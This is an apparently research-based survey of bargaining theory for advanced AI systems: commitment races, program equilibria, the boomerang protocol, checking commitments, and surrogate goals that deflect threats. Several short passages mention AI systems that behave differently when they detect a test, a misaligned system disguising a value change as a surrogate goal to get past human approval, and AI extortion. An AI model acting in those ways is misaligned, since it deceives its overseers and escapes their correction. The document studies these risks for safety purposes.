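Insisting on 60% is better if r is above 2/3. An agent that puts r at 0.8 expects an average of 48% from insisting. If it meets another agent with the same belief, both insist and get nothing. Each follows the policy that is best according to its own prior, and neither policy allows for a change of mind.

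According to Soto, an agent can't escape this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem applies to that decision. If the decision depends on everything the agent has learned, other agents can influence it through that information. Otherwise, the agent is following a policy fixed in advance.

One commenter proposed that agents let their decisions depend on their own calculations but not on what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, though they would lose some bets like the one on the digit of pi. Soto doubted that calculations differ cleanly from observations, and thought other agents might refuse to give up the advantage of ignoring certain calculations. The compromise works well for an agent that can be confident others have adopted it too.

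Different standards of fairness cause a similar problem. Suppose two agents are dividing 10. The first thinks a fair split is 5 each, and the second thinks it is 6 for itself and 4 for the first. If both use graded refusal, the first accepts the second's proposal slightly less than five times in six, so the second would do slightly better to propose an even split. But the second accepts an even split slightly less than four times in five, so the first would do slightly better to offer it 6. Each agent's policy gives the other a reason to change its standard, and Soto sees no reason for either agent to assume that the other will be the one to adapt.

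Greater intelligence may not settle this. Soto points out that as a Go-playing system improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself. More capable agents find better ways to cooperate, but also to take a little more for themselves. The optimistic view is right only if the improvement in cooperation outweighs the improvement in taking more.

Competition might eliminate agents that make rash commitments. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth and tend to go broke sooner than gamblers who limit their stakes. But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to exploiters, so it is unclear which kind would survive. Soto thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

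### Why skill at other problems may not carry over

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, rejects the comparison between Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a reliable way to reach it, which better technology could provide. In Chicken, each agent prefers a different good outcome. An AI system could excel at engineering, planning on its own, and solving problems where everyone shares a goal, and still be unable to resolve that disagreement.

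He argues that demanding a fair share and backing the demand with graded refusal prevents conflict only if either nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the same policy or the opponent chooses its policy as a best response.

DiGiovanni finds both assumptions implausible. To avoid being exploited, an agent that insists on a fair share does not choose its policy in response to its opponent's. Its opponent may reason the same way and insist on more than a fair share.

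Two agents that both accept updateless decision theory may still adopt different policies, because they might describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. Experience would not necessarily make their policies more similar. How well a bargaining method works depends on the opponents it is used against, so agents that have faced different opponents may learn to favor different methods.

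Some advocates of updateless reasoning expect it to spread because agents that use it do better. DiGiovanni replies that an agent following causal decision theory can get the same benefits, without being updateless in general, by making commitments that others will see and respond to. An agent gains no such advantage from holding to a fair demand if its opponent commits without seeing that demand. Updateless agents also have to convince others that they are updateless, which may be hard if most agents normally respond to new information.

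If two updateless agents ignore each other's demands, they are again playing Chicken with simultaneous choices, and they crash if each thinks the other is unlikely to Dare.

The argument that a race will end in conflict requires that capable agents fix their policies before they can compare their reasoning, that at least some of them consider a larger share worth the risk of a fight, and that their beliefs about each other are wrong in a way that makes their demands clash. DiGiovanni doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of agents. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but that arguments from updateless reasoning don't justify much confidence in this.

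### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent may also commit badly because it never thought of some possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, in which an agent has thought of a possibility but doesn't know whether it is true. They worry that commitment races might push early AI systems into updateless policies while there are still many possibilities these systems haven't thought of.

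Under their proposal, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility revises its prior to include it, then follows the policy that would have looked best under the revised prior. It still doesn't change its policy merely because it has learned that an opponent has committed.

Open-mindedness could help in Kokotajlo's example of two AI systems that go to war over different standards of fairness. If one system had never considered the other's standard, it could now ask whether it would have committed to accepting either standard. DiGiovanni agrees that open-mindedness helps with oversights like this. But it doesn't help if both systems had considered both standards and each still chose to insist on its own.

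It is also unclear how much of an agent's current knowledge should go into the revised prior. Kokotajlo raised this problem for any agent that tries to do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. If the wiser self knows that threats are common, it may decide to give in, which gives others a reason to make threats. If it knows too little, it may make commitments that the present agent can see are foolish.

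Soto thinks that open-minded updatelessness leaves the basic trade-off in place and mainly helps identify which partial commitments are likely to be safe. One commenter defended it as a general standard, arguing that the theory can itself recommend a firmer commitment if an agent knows of a specific reason why others would punish it for being open-minded. If the agent knows of none, the commenter argued, it seems arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will do harm.

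### A claimed solution and its retraction

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence need not hurry to commit, provided it does so before it simulates other agents and learns their commitments, and before its own thinking becomes too elaborate for them to simulate. Within those limits, the paper argued, it can think for as long as it likes without looking at the other agents, then choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with theirs.

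The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if the agents' demands add up to slightly more than is available. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with x percent, then x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, so each gets 47%. The second penalty discourages an agent from demanding 70% in the hope of meeting one that asks for only 30%. Without that penalty, the agent could still keep 49% if the gamble failed.

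Larger overlaps cost much more under the same rule.

| Each demands | Each ends up with |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 47% |
| 55% | 35% |
| 60% | 20% |

The post's author soon became less confident. On 13 April 2025 he put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine another agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later he said he had found a potentially fatal flaw.

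The flaw concerns opponents that have made themselves as unresponsive as "a rock with an ultimatum". An agent could add an exception to its commitment to yield to any such opponent that bound itself without knowing about the exception. This saves the agent from some fights, and it apparently doesn't encourage more opponents to bind themselves, since any that did so because of the exception would know about it and not qualify. But if many agents add the exception, opponents that bind themselves for other reasons, unaware of it, win, so rash commitment is again advantageous for them.

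A commenter on the 2025 post suggested a way around this. Refusing a rock's ultimatum can't change the rock, but it can discourage agents from turning themselves into rocks. If many rocks were once unfair bargainers that hid their origins, agents will come to suspect and refuse all rocks. For this to work, a simple agent deciding whether to become a rock must be influenced by the responses it would get from much more complex agents, even though it can't simulate them. The author thought this might be possible if the complex agents' decisions come from simpler reasoning that the simple agent can follow. He still thinks his penalty rule helps keep small overlaps from escalating, but no longer claims that agents can easily avoid influencing each other before they commit.

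## Delayed and conditional commitments

In the 60% case, two AI systems end up with nothing because neither can see the other's demand until both demands are final. One remedy would be to keep every commitment revocable for a while, so that the systems can discover a clash while they can still change their demands. Another would be to let each side's commitment depend on the other's.

### The boomerang protocol

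Under the proposed boomerang protocol, an agent publishes its commitment on a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain or an international body. For a fixed period, the agent can still withdraw the commitment, like a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window and gets one chance to catch it on its way back.

Before the period ends, the agent submits its final decision as a hash, a short code computed from the text of the decision. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once the agent reveals the text, everyone can check that the two match. Before hashing the text, the agent adds random characters to it, because others could otherwise hash each of the few possible decisions and see which one matches. An agent may condition its decision on a commitment that becomes final before its own, but not on one that becomes final later.

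Suppose that systems A and B both want 60% and that the tentative period lasts one minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | A publishes a demand for 60% |
| 0:02 | B, which has not yet seen A's demand, also publishes a demand for 60% |
| 0:53 | B submits the hash of its decision to withdraw if A does not |
| 0:55 | A submits the hash of its decision to keep its demand |
| 1:01 | A's tentative period ends |
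| 1:02 | B's tentative period ends |
| 1:07 | Both have revealed their decisions, so A's demand binds, B's lapses and B takes 40% |

B's conditional decision is safe. If two systems without demands would split the resource evenly, B's share depends on the two decisions as follows.

| B's decision | If A keeps its demand | If A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Keep regardless | 0% | 60% |
| Withdraw regardless | 40% | 50% |
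| Withdraw only if A keeps | 40% | 60% |

The last row is never worse than the others. If A expects B to choose it, A gets 60% by keeping its demand and 40% by withdrawing, so it keeps the demand. In another equilibrium, B keeps its demand regardless and A, expecting this, withdraws. The protocol makes that outcome less likely, since both systems know who published first and only B has a safe option. But B might hold out anyway to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Anonymity would remove this motive, but also the benefits of a good reputation.

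A delay could merely postpone the race. If either system could end its tentative period early, both would rush to do it, so the period is the same length for everyone. A might also try to bind itself informally by telling B at 0:10 that it will never withdraw. To discourage this, the protocol lets anyone who learns a final decision too early cancel the commitment, so telling B would let B cancel A's demand. Submitting the hash very early would also hint that A did not intend to withdraw, and a further rule could forbid submissions until part of the period has passed.

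The systems still race to publish first. In the example, the winner gets 20 percentage points more than the loser, and the gap would be 98 points if both had demanded 99%. If each is equally likely to win, each gets 50% on average, slightly more than the 48% it could expect in the race without the protocol. The systems avoid the clash but still have reason to publish before thinking and to spend resources on speed.

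Hasty commitments can also be bad for both sides. In a version of Chicken that accompanies the proposal, Alice gains 10 by daring, while Bob loses 20 by swerving into a shrubbery. During the tentative period, Bob notices that both could stop if he admitted that Alice is braver and paid her a little. Alice would then gain 11, and Bob would lose only 1. But Alice can't safely withdraw her commitment unless her decision can depend on Bob's later promise, which the rules above forbid. An extra rule lets Bob permit this dependence and lets Alice decline it. She may want to decline because her inability to respond to Bob is what makes him swerve. She could also keep turning down offers in the hope of a better one until time runs out, so the protocol would need a deadline for new offers.

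All of this assumes agents can't easily commit elsewhere. An agent with another way to bind itself at 0:01 has no need to wait a minute. The shared system would have to be easier to use or more credible than the alternatives, perhaps because everyone else uses it, and its members might have to punish those who go around it, though each would prefer to leave the punishing to the others. A could also get around the system by announcing its decision publicly and paying a reliable third party to add the random characters and submit the hash. B would then know the decision but lack the exact text it needs to cancel A's commitment. Agents would probably accept such rules more readily before they knew which of them was fastest.

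### Programs that read each other

Program games formalize commitments that depend on one another. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) described a game in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the others' text before it outputs an action, and must eventually stop. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by changing only their own program.

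In the prisoner's dilemma, one such program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Its results against two simpler programs, with the payoffs used earlier for the repeated game, are as follows.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
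| CliqueBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players play only once, but two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

CliqueBot is fragile because two independently written versions defect against each other if they differ by even a single space. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses two more robust designs, one of which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two programs of this kind do cooperate, even though each seems to need the other's answer first. But if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible.

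The other design, from *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so a chain involves 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier run copies that move. A program that always defects gets 5 when this design cooperates unconditionally and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2, which is less than it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this program and the proof-based kind also cooperate with each other.

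With three or more players, the simulations can multiply faster than they end, because each program has to run several others. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which set how deep the simulations go.

### The commitment folk theorem

Tennenholtz also showed that programs can sustain far more than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a more complete result for two-player games with finitely many actions. They describe a set of commitment devices that players can choose from or decline to use. With these devices, every outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum is an equilibrium, including outcomes that need a shared random draw. A player's guaranteed minimum is the most it can get when the other player does its best to keep that payoff low.

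In the proof, each player submits a proposed joint plan, a random number and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices combine the two numbers into a random draw that neither player can bias. If the plans differ, each device plays the fallback action, which holds the other player to its minimum. In a simple version for Chicken, each player writes 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, Player 1 Dares and Player 2 Swerves, and otherwise the roles are reversed. A player who picks a number at random gets 3 on average, whatever the other writes.

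The devices respond to the text of the other side's commitment, not to the resulting action. Kalai and colleagues explain why with an example in which two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, so no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

The theorem identifies possible equilibrium outcomes but doesn't predict which one will occur. In Symmetric Chicken, a driver whose opponent is sure to Dare can still get 1 by swerving, so the guaranteed minimum is 1. In equilibrium, either driver can get 5 while the other gets 1, or both can get 3. Another equilibrium is a joint plan to crash one time in six and Swerve together otherwise, which gives each driver 1 on average. A pair of programs could be stuck with that plan because neither driver gains by changing its program alone.

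Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among so many equilibria takes a lot of coordination. They compare this to an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think two people who can talk beforehand will probably manage this. But each contract sets a different price, so talking helps only if buyer and seller can agree on a price, which is the original bargaining problem.

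### Demands that give way

A system in the 60% case could commit to demanding 60% but accepting whatever is left if the other side has made a conflicting demand. If its opponent has already committed to 60%, the system gets 40% instead of ending up in conflict. But an opponent that learns of this condition before choosing its demand will ask for 99%. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a system that foresees this may keep its demand unconditional. If both systems do this, they end up in conflict.

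DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example with two AI assistants that are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, Slot 2 is worth the reverse, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. Each player considers two programs:

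- An insisting program always chooses its owner's favourite slot.
- A yielding program also chooses its owner's favourite slot, but gives way if it reads that the other program is an insisting one.

Against a yielding program, insisting earns 3 and yielding earns 0, because two yielding programs ask for different slots. Against an insisting program, insisting earns 0 and yielding earns 1. Insisting is therefore better if the other program has more than a 1/4 chance of yielding. If both players put that chance at 1/2, both insist and they don't meet. Letting the programs read each other doesn't help, because both players have submitted programs that ignore what they read.

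Graded refusal makes a revocable demand harder to exploit, because an opponent gains nothing by asking for more than the system considers fair. But if the system considers an even split fair and the opponent locked in a demand for 60% without knowing this policy, they will still end up in conflict about one time in six. The boomerang protocol limits exploitation by having an agent give way only to demands that others published before its own. Renegotiation programs are also meant to avoid exploitation, by keeping their demands and looking for a less harmful outcome only if conflict results.

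### Transparency also helps threateners

In the extortion example, the target concedes only if it thinks the chance of the damage is above 4/9. Suppose it puts that chance at 30% because it suspects a bluff. A threatener that is really committed can reveal its code and raise the estimate to nearly 100%, so the target gives up its 4. Transparency therefore helps committed threateners and hurts those that are bluffing. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* makes the same point about aggressive demands, which become more attractive as they become more credible.

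Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI system may have reason to change its goals if others can partly observe them. Different goals could make its promises more believable, but could also make it better at blackmail or at resisting blackmail.

A target can use the same openness to show that it will refuse. Under the folk theorem, there is an equilibrium in which the target concedes and loses 4, and another in which nobody makes a threat. Conceding counts as acceptable to the target because a threatener that binds itself to do the damage after a refusal can ensure that the target loses at least 4. Which equilibrium the agents reach may depend on which agent reads the other's commitment first.

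### Which conflicts better commitments could prevent

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) distinguish several reasons why highly capable AI systems might fight even though another outcome would be better for all of them. Better commitment technology addresses only some of these causes.

Two of the causes of conflict are the informational and commitment problems that Powell describes in wars between states. An informational problem arises, for example, when a system is stronger than its opponent believes but can't prove it, or won't reveal how it would fight. Systems that could disclose information and commit credibly enough could avoid both kinds of conflict. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the folk theorem to commitment devices that reveal private information only if the other side's device meets certain conditions.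 A system could, for instance, show its true strength only to a program that won't use the information to attack.

Miscoordination is a separate cause, since two fully transparent systems can still make incompatible demands, as the assistants in the scheduling game do. Finally, some systems may want conflict for its own sake, or may not mind a conflict that is terrible for people. Neither disclosure nor commitment solves these problems on its own.

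Clifton and colleagues also see obstacles to solving the problems of information and commitment. Adopting tools for cooperation may be risky early in a competition between several powerful AI systems, and fundamental computational limits may restrict what one system can prove to another. Developers might also settle on designs that lack the necessary abilities, even if the resulting systems try to do what their operators want.

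### Checking a commitment in practice

In a program game, every player sees the program that will actually act. Real agents would have to establish that the program they are shown is the right one. One system could hand over a copy of itself for inspection, but the recipient needs to know that the copy is genuine and that no other copy, perhaps one that is currently offline, will act differently. Giving away a full copy may also be dangerous for the system that does it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the mechanisms that advanced AI systems might use to commit, and the practical problems with them.

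The inspector then must work out what the program would do. Running it on many offers may be enough if the other side is bound to use exactly that program. But a neural network may behave differently when it detects a test, or when it receives an offer the inspector didn't try. For some conditional commitments, the inspector must also know how the program would have responded to commitments that nobody made.

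Agents today usually have much less access than this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can often query a deployed model but can't see its weights. Sometimes agents know little more about each other than that they come from the same company or model family. The paper's version of a program game therefore gives each program only a belief about its opponent's code.

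Some of the technology for stronger checks already exists. Secure processors can sign a statement about which software they have loaded, a procedure called remote attestation. Nvidia has supported it on its data-centre chips since the H100. Apple publishes the software for its Private Cloud Compute servers, and its devices send requests only to servers that can prove they are running a published version. Attestation shows which program is running, but not what the program will do or whether its owner has another one.

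Attestation is also weakest against the machine's owner, whom a negotiating partner has most reason to distrust. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. It extracted secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Two rivals would therefore probably want a host that neither controls.

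Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights or requiring trust in hardware. In *zkLLM*, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang (2024) reported producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be fast enough for a single high-stakes offer, but it would be slow for a long negotiation. The proof also doesn't prevent the owner from using a different model after the talks.

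The remaining task is to deter agents from abandoning the commitment. Smart contracts already carry out payments that depend on other contracts, and could hold a deposit that an agent forfeits if it backs down. They work well when the bargain concerns assets on the same blockchain. For anything else, someone has to report to the contract what happened, and losing a deposit may not deter a party with far more at stake. Ordinary law can also support conditional commitments. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that countries could pass climate bills whose obligations depend on the terms of other countries' bills, though each legislature could still repeal its own.

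As of 2026, tools such as attestation and deposits exist separately, but there seems to be no public example of two rival developers combining them to let their AI systems make binding commitments that each side can check. A system could use attestation to show which negotiating program it is running and a deposit to back its offer. The other side would still have to trust that the program has no hidden exceptions and that its owner won't bypass it.

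## Surrogate goals: redirecting threats to something harmless

If a threatener has already committed to carrying out its threat, a target that refuses still suffers the damage, even if each can read the other's code. A surrogate goal is a new goal that an agent adopts so that threats target the new goal instead of what the agent originally cares about. The target may still give in, but if it refuses, the threatener destroys nothing the target originally valued.

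According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may well pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying, but if she refuses and Bob carries out the threat, she is still alive.

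People would find it hard to change their goals like this. Baumann expects the method to suit advanced AI systems better, since developers could give a system its surrogate goal from the start.

### The deflection in numbers

In the earlier extortion example, the target gives the threatener 4 if it concedes. If it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 9 and the threatener loses 1. Suppose the target concedes half the time and the threatener always carries out its threat after a refusal. The target now adopts a surrogate goal, which the threatener can harm by giving up 0.9. The target minds this harm as much as the original damage, so it still concedes half the time.

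| | Threat against the original goal | Threat against the surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's expected gain | ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5 | ½ × 4 − ½ × 0.9 = 1.55 |
| Target's expected loss, by its original values | ½ × 4 + ½ × 9 = 6.5 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 |
| Target's expected loss, by its new values | 6.5 | ½ × 4 + ½ × 9 = 6.5 |

The threatener gains 0.05 by switching to the surrogate, and the target loses 4.5 less by its original values. All of that reduction comes from threats the target refuses. A target that always concedes loses 4 either way, so a surrogate goal doesn't help it.

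The result depends on several quantities staying the same, though some can change more than others.

- **The rate of concession.** If the target concedes to surrogate threats with probability q, the threatener expects 4q − 0.9(1 − q) = 4.9q − 0.9 from making one. This falls below 1.5 once q is less than about 49%, and the threatener then goes back to the original threat.
- **The demand.** Each extra point that the threatener demands costs the target half a point on average.
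- **The number of threats.** Each surrogate threat costs the target 2 instead of 6.5, so the target ends up worse off only if its new goal attracts more than 3.25 times as many threats.

A surrogate goal also works only if the threatener targets it alone. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could violate both goals by killing her. Even if the goals were unrelated, he might threaten both to put more pressure on her. In the example, carrying out both threats would reduce Bob's payoff by 1.9, but making them is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a concession from 50% to about 59%. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as one under which larger spheres are worse. A threatener who wants more pressure can then threaten a larger sphere instead of adding a threat to the original goal.

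### What the threatener has to believe

Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes about Alice. If she has changed her goals but he thinks it is a trick, he threatens her life, and she responds as she would have before. The surrogate goal has then failed, but she is no worse off than without it.

If Alice could fool Bob, she would do better to pretend her goals had changed than to change them, because he would threaten to make the sphere and she could ignore him without losing anything she cares about. Bob therefore has good reason to doubt her. Once Alice has really changed, she also has a reason to hide it, because she now dreads threats involving spheres. Baumann concludes that it is easier to announce the change before making it. With AI systems, a threatener might be able to check whether its target really has the goal by running a faithful simulation of it.

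### Threatener-neutrality

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats against the agent more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He argues that a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible, because a friendly one helps extorters take resources, while a hostile one gives them a reason to punish agents for adopting it. They would aim this punishment at the original goal, since that is all the agent cares about when it decides whether to adopt the surrogate.

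Flatly refusing to give in to threats is threatener-hostile in this sense. An agent can combine this refusal with a surrogate goal, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first so that any punishment for refusing is directed at the surrogate.

Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change. Better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap, or demand for platinum elsewhere could make them expensive. Baumann recommends a surrogate whose vulnerability rises and falls with that of the original goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind, in which a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. Either threat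 would cost the rival $100.

If the two threats cost exactly the same, however, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the target could be slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. In the running example, if both threats cost 1 and the target concedes to the original threat 49% of the time instead of 50%, the threatener expects 1.45 from that threat and 1.5 from the surrogate one. But if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, the target refuses more often than before and its expected loss rises from 6.5 to 6.55.

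With a surrogate goal, the target doesn't have to know what deal would be fair or how likely a threat is. To buy off potential threateners with a fixed payment instead, it would have to estimate how much they could otherwise extract.

### Concession equivalence

An agent can get the same effect without changing its values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a policy for answering surrogate threats, which are threats to do something costly to the threatener but harmless to the target's original goal. Suppose a surrogate threat is as credible as a threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. The policy is "α-concession-equivalent" if, for every demand, the target is equally likely to concede to either threat. In the running example, α is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If α is barely above 1, the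 Center calls the policy just "concession-equivalent".

A threatener facing this policy prefers the surrogate threat, because it works just as often and harms the threatener less when it fails. The threatener has almost no reason to change its demand. Both parties therefore do better whatever the demand is, which makes the policy an approximate safe Pareto improvement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, develops the general theory.

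An agent that has kept its original values is tempted to abandon the policy when a surrogate threat arrives, because it loses 4 by conceding and nothing by refusing. A surrogate goal removes this temptation by making the agent care about the threatened harm. Without such a goal, the agent needs a binding commitment or an updateless way of making decisions. Baumann points out that an updateless agent would take surrogate threats seriously without modifying itself, provided this was the best policy from the start.

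### When the surrogate is too easy to threaten

A threatener usually knows the drawbacks of making each threat better than its target does. For example, it may have a reputation to protect, or allies who would object to one threat but not the other. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, shows that the target therefore faces a trade-off. Reducing the drawbacks of threatening the surrogate makes the threatener more likely to choose it, but also improves the threatener's bargaining position.

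If the two sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution and the threat is fully credible, the demand equals half the difference between the damage and the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat. In the running example this is (9 − 1)/2 = 4, and a surrogate threat that costs the threatener 0.9 to carry out raises it to 4.05. Now suppose the threatener's costs for the two threats are independent and normally distributed around their averages, each with a standard deviation of 0.2.

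| How much less the surrogate threat costs on average | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Average rise in the demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 99.8% | 0.40 |

For a target that refuses half of all threats, moving from the top row to the bottom one avoids about 2.24 in damage per threat and adds about 0.17 to what the target concedes. The move is clearly worthwhile here because the damage avoided is much larger than the rise in the demand. The case weakens if threats do less damage or if the threatener's costs are harder to predict. The calculation also ignores people who start making threats only because the costs of doing so have fallen.

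The threatener may be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers a threatener that does very badly if it picks a target that can hardly be threatened, and gains little if it picks an especially vulnerable one. Suppose it knows how vulnerable the original goal is, but its estimate for the surrogate could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. It will then threaten the surrogate instead only if its middle estimate for the surrogate is at least 1.65 times as high as for the original goal. If the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 7.4, the middle estimate has to be 7.4 times as high. Other threateners are less cautious, and some would even prefer the uncertain target. Baumann doesn't claim to know which kind is more common.

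### Doubts that the goal is real

Even small doubts can prevent deflection. Suppose the threatener in the running example thinks that the target would ignore surrogate threats if its new goal were fake. If the surrogate threat has a cost of 0.9, the threatener prefers it only when at least 98% sure that the goal is real. If the threatener is 90% sure, the cost has to be below about 0.55, so α has to be at least 1.83. If it is less than 75% sure, it prefers the original threat even when the surrogate threat has no cost. A target can therefore compensate a threatener for some risk that the goal is fake, as the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests, but not for a risk this large.

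An agent's behaviour is often the best evidence of what it cares about. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that somebody who keeps taking precautions against death evidently wants to live. A well-designed surrogate goal leaves no such evidence, because it isn't supposed to affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. The agent could prove that it cares by spending resources on the surrogate, but that is wasteful. Outsiders wouldn't need such evidence if they could inspect the agent's goals directly, but neural networks are hard to interpret.

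### Side effects on ordinary behaviour

An agent with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned may act on that goal even when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes. Baumann uses a very specific sphere to avoid this problem, since such an object hardly ever turns up by accident.

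He also proposes a dormant goal, which becomes active only when somebody threatens the agent. The agent would then object only to spheres made to carry out a threat. For this to work, the agent has to tell threats apart from mutually beneficial trade, which is difficult for the reasons discussed earlier.

A dormant goal would allow a more ambitious version, in which the agent comes to oppose something its original values favour. Carrying out the threat would then benefit the agent's owner. Baumann considers this version especially fragile. If the goal became active at the wrong time, the agent would work against an outcome its owner wanted.

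### Successors that drop the goal

The target in the running example still loses 6.5 on average by its new values, so it has the same reason to adopt a second surrogate goal as it had to adopt the first. Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. The agent might replace the platinum sphere with something else or build a successor that doesn't care about spheres at all. Threateners who can't keep track of these changes may go back to threatening the original goal, which they know the agent still has.

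Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals, although a complete ban on changing them might rule out improvements that nobody has thought of yet. He does not think the problem is insurmountable, and thinks it may not arise for updateless agents.

### Several targets at once

Alice's relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob can pressure only one person at a time by threatening a surrogate, but he can pressure the whole family by threatening to kill Alice, so he may prefer the original threat. If everybody shares one surrogate goal, people who cared little about the original goal may face threats that would otherwise have concerned only others.

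Baumann's answer is to match original goals with surrogates so that agents with similar original goals also have similar surrogates. But the choice of surrogate is arbitrary, so agents that can't communicate may not settle on the same matching. Some agents may also do better by departing from it, for instance because an unusual surrogate goal might attract fewer threats.

### Adopting the goal too late

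Suppose an owner plans to give its AI system a surrogate goal next year but fixes the system's policy on threats today. The owner expects future threats to be harmless, so it sees little reason to concede and chooses a tough policy. Threateners then get fewer concessions from surrogate threats and go back to threatening the original goal. If the system instead adopts the surrogate goal first and then chooses its own policy, it treats a surrogate threat as a potential loss of 9 and has no such reason to be tougher. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk says that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. All safe Pareto improvements face the wider problem that agents might still have an incentive to bargain harder.

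Safety rules could also delay the adoption of surrogate goals until it is too late. A developer might forbid its AI system from changing its own values without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. The exception would need careful wording, since a misaligned system might try to pass off some other change as a surrogate goal.

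### Flags, single combat and counting coup

People sometimes care about symbols in a way that resembles a surrogate goal. Baumann mentions the anger many feel when somebody burns a flag or a holy book, even though the burning does no direct harm to the country or religion. He calls the comparison debatable, and presumably nobody chose to feel this way to deflect threats. The anger can also lead to real violence, whereas a surrogate goal is supposed to keep the harm symbolic.

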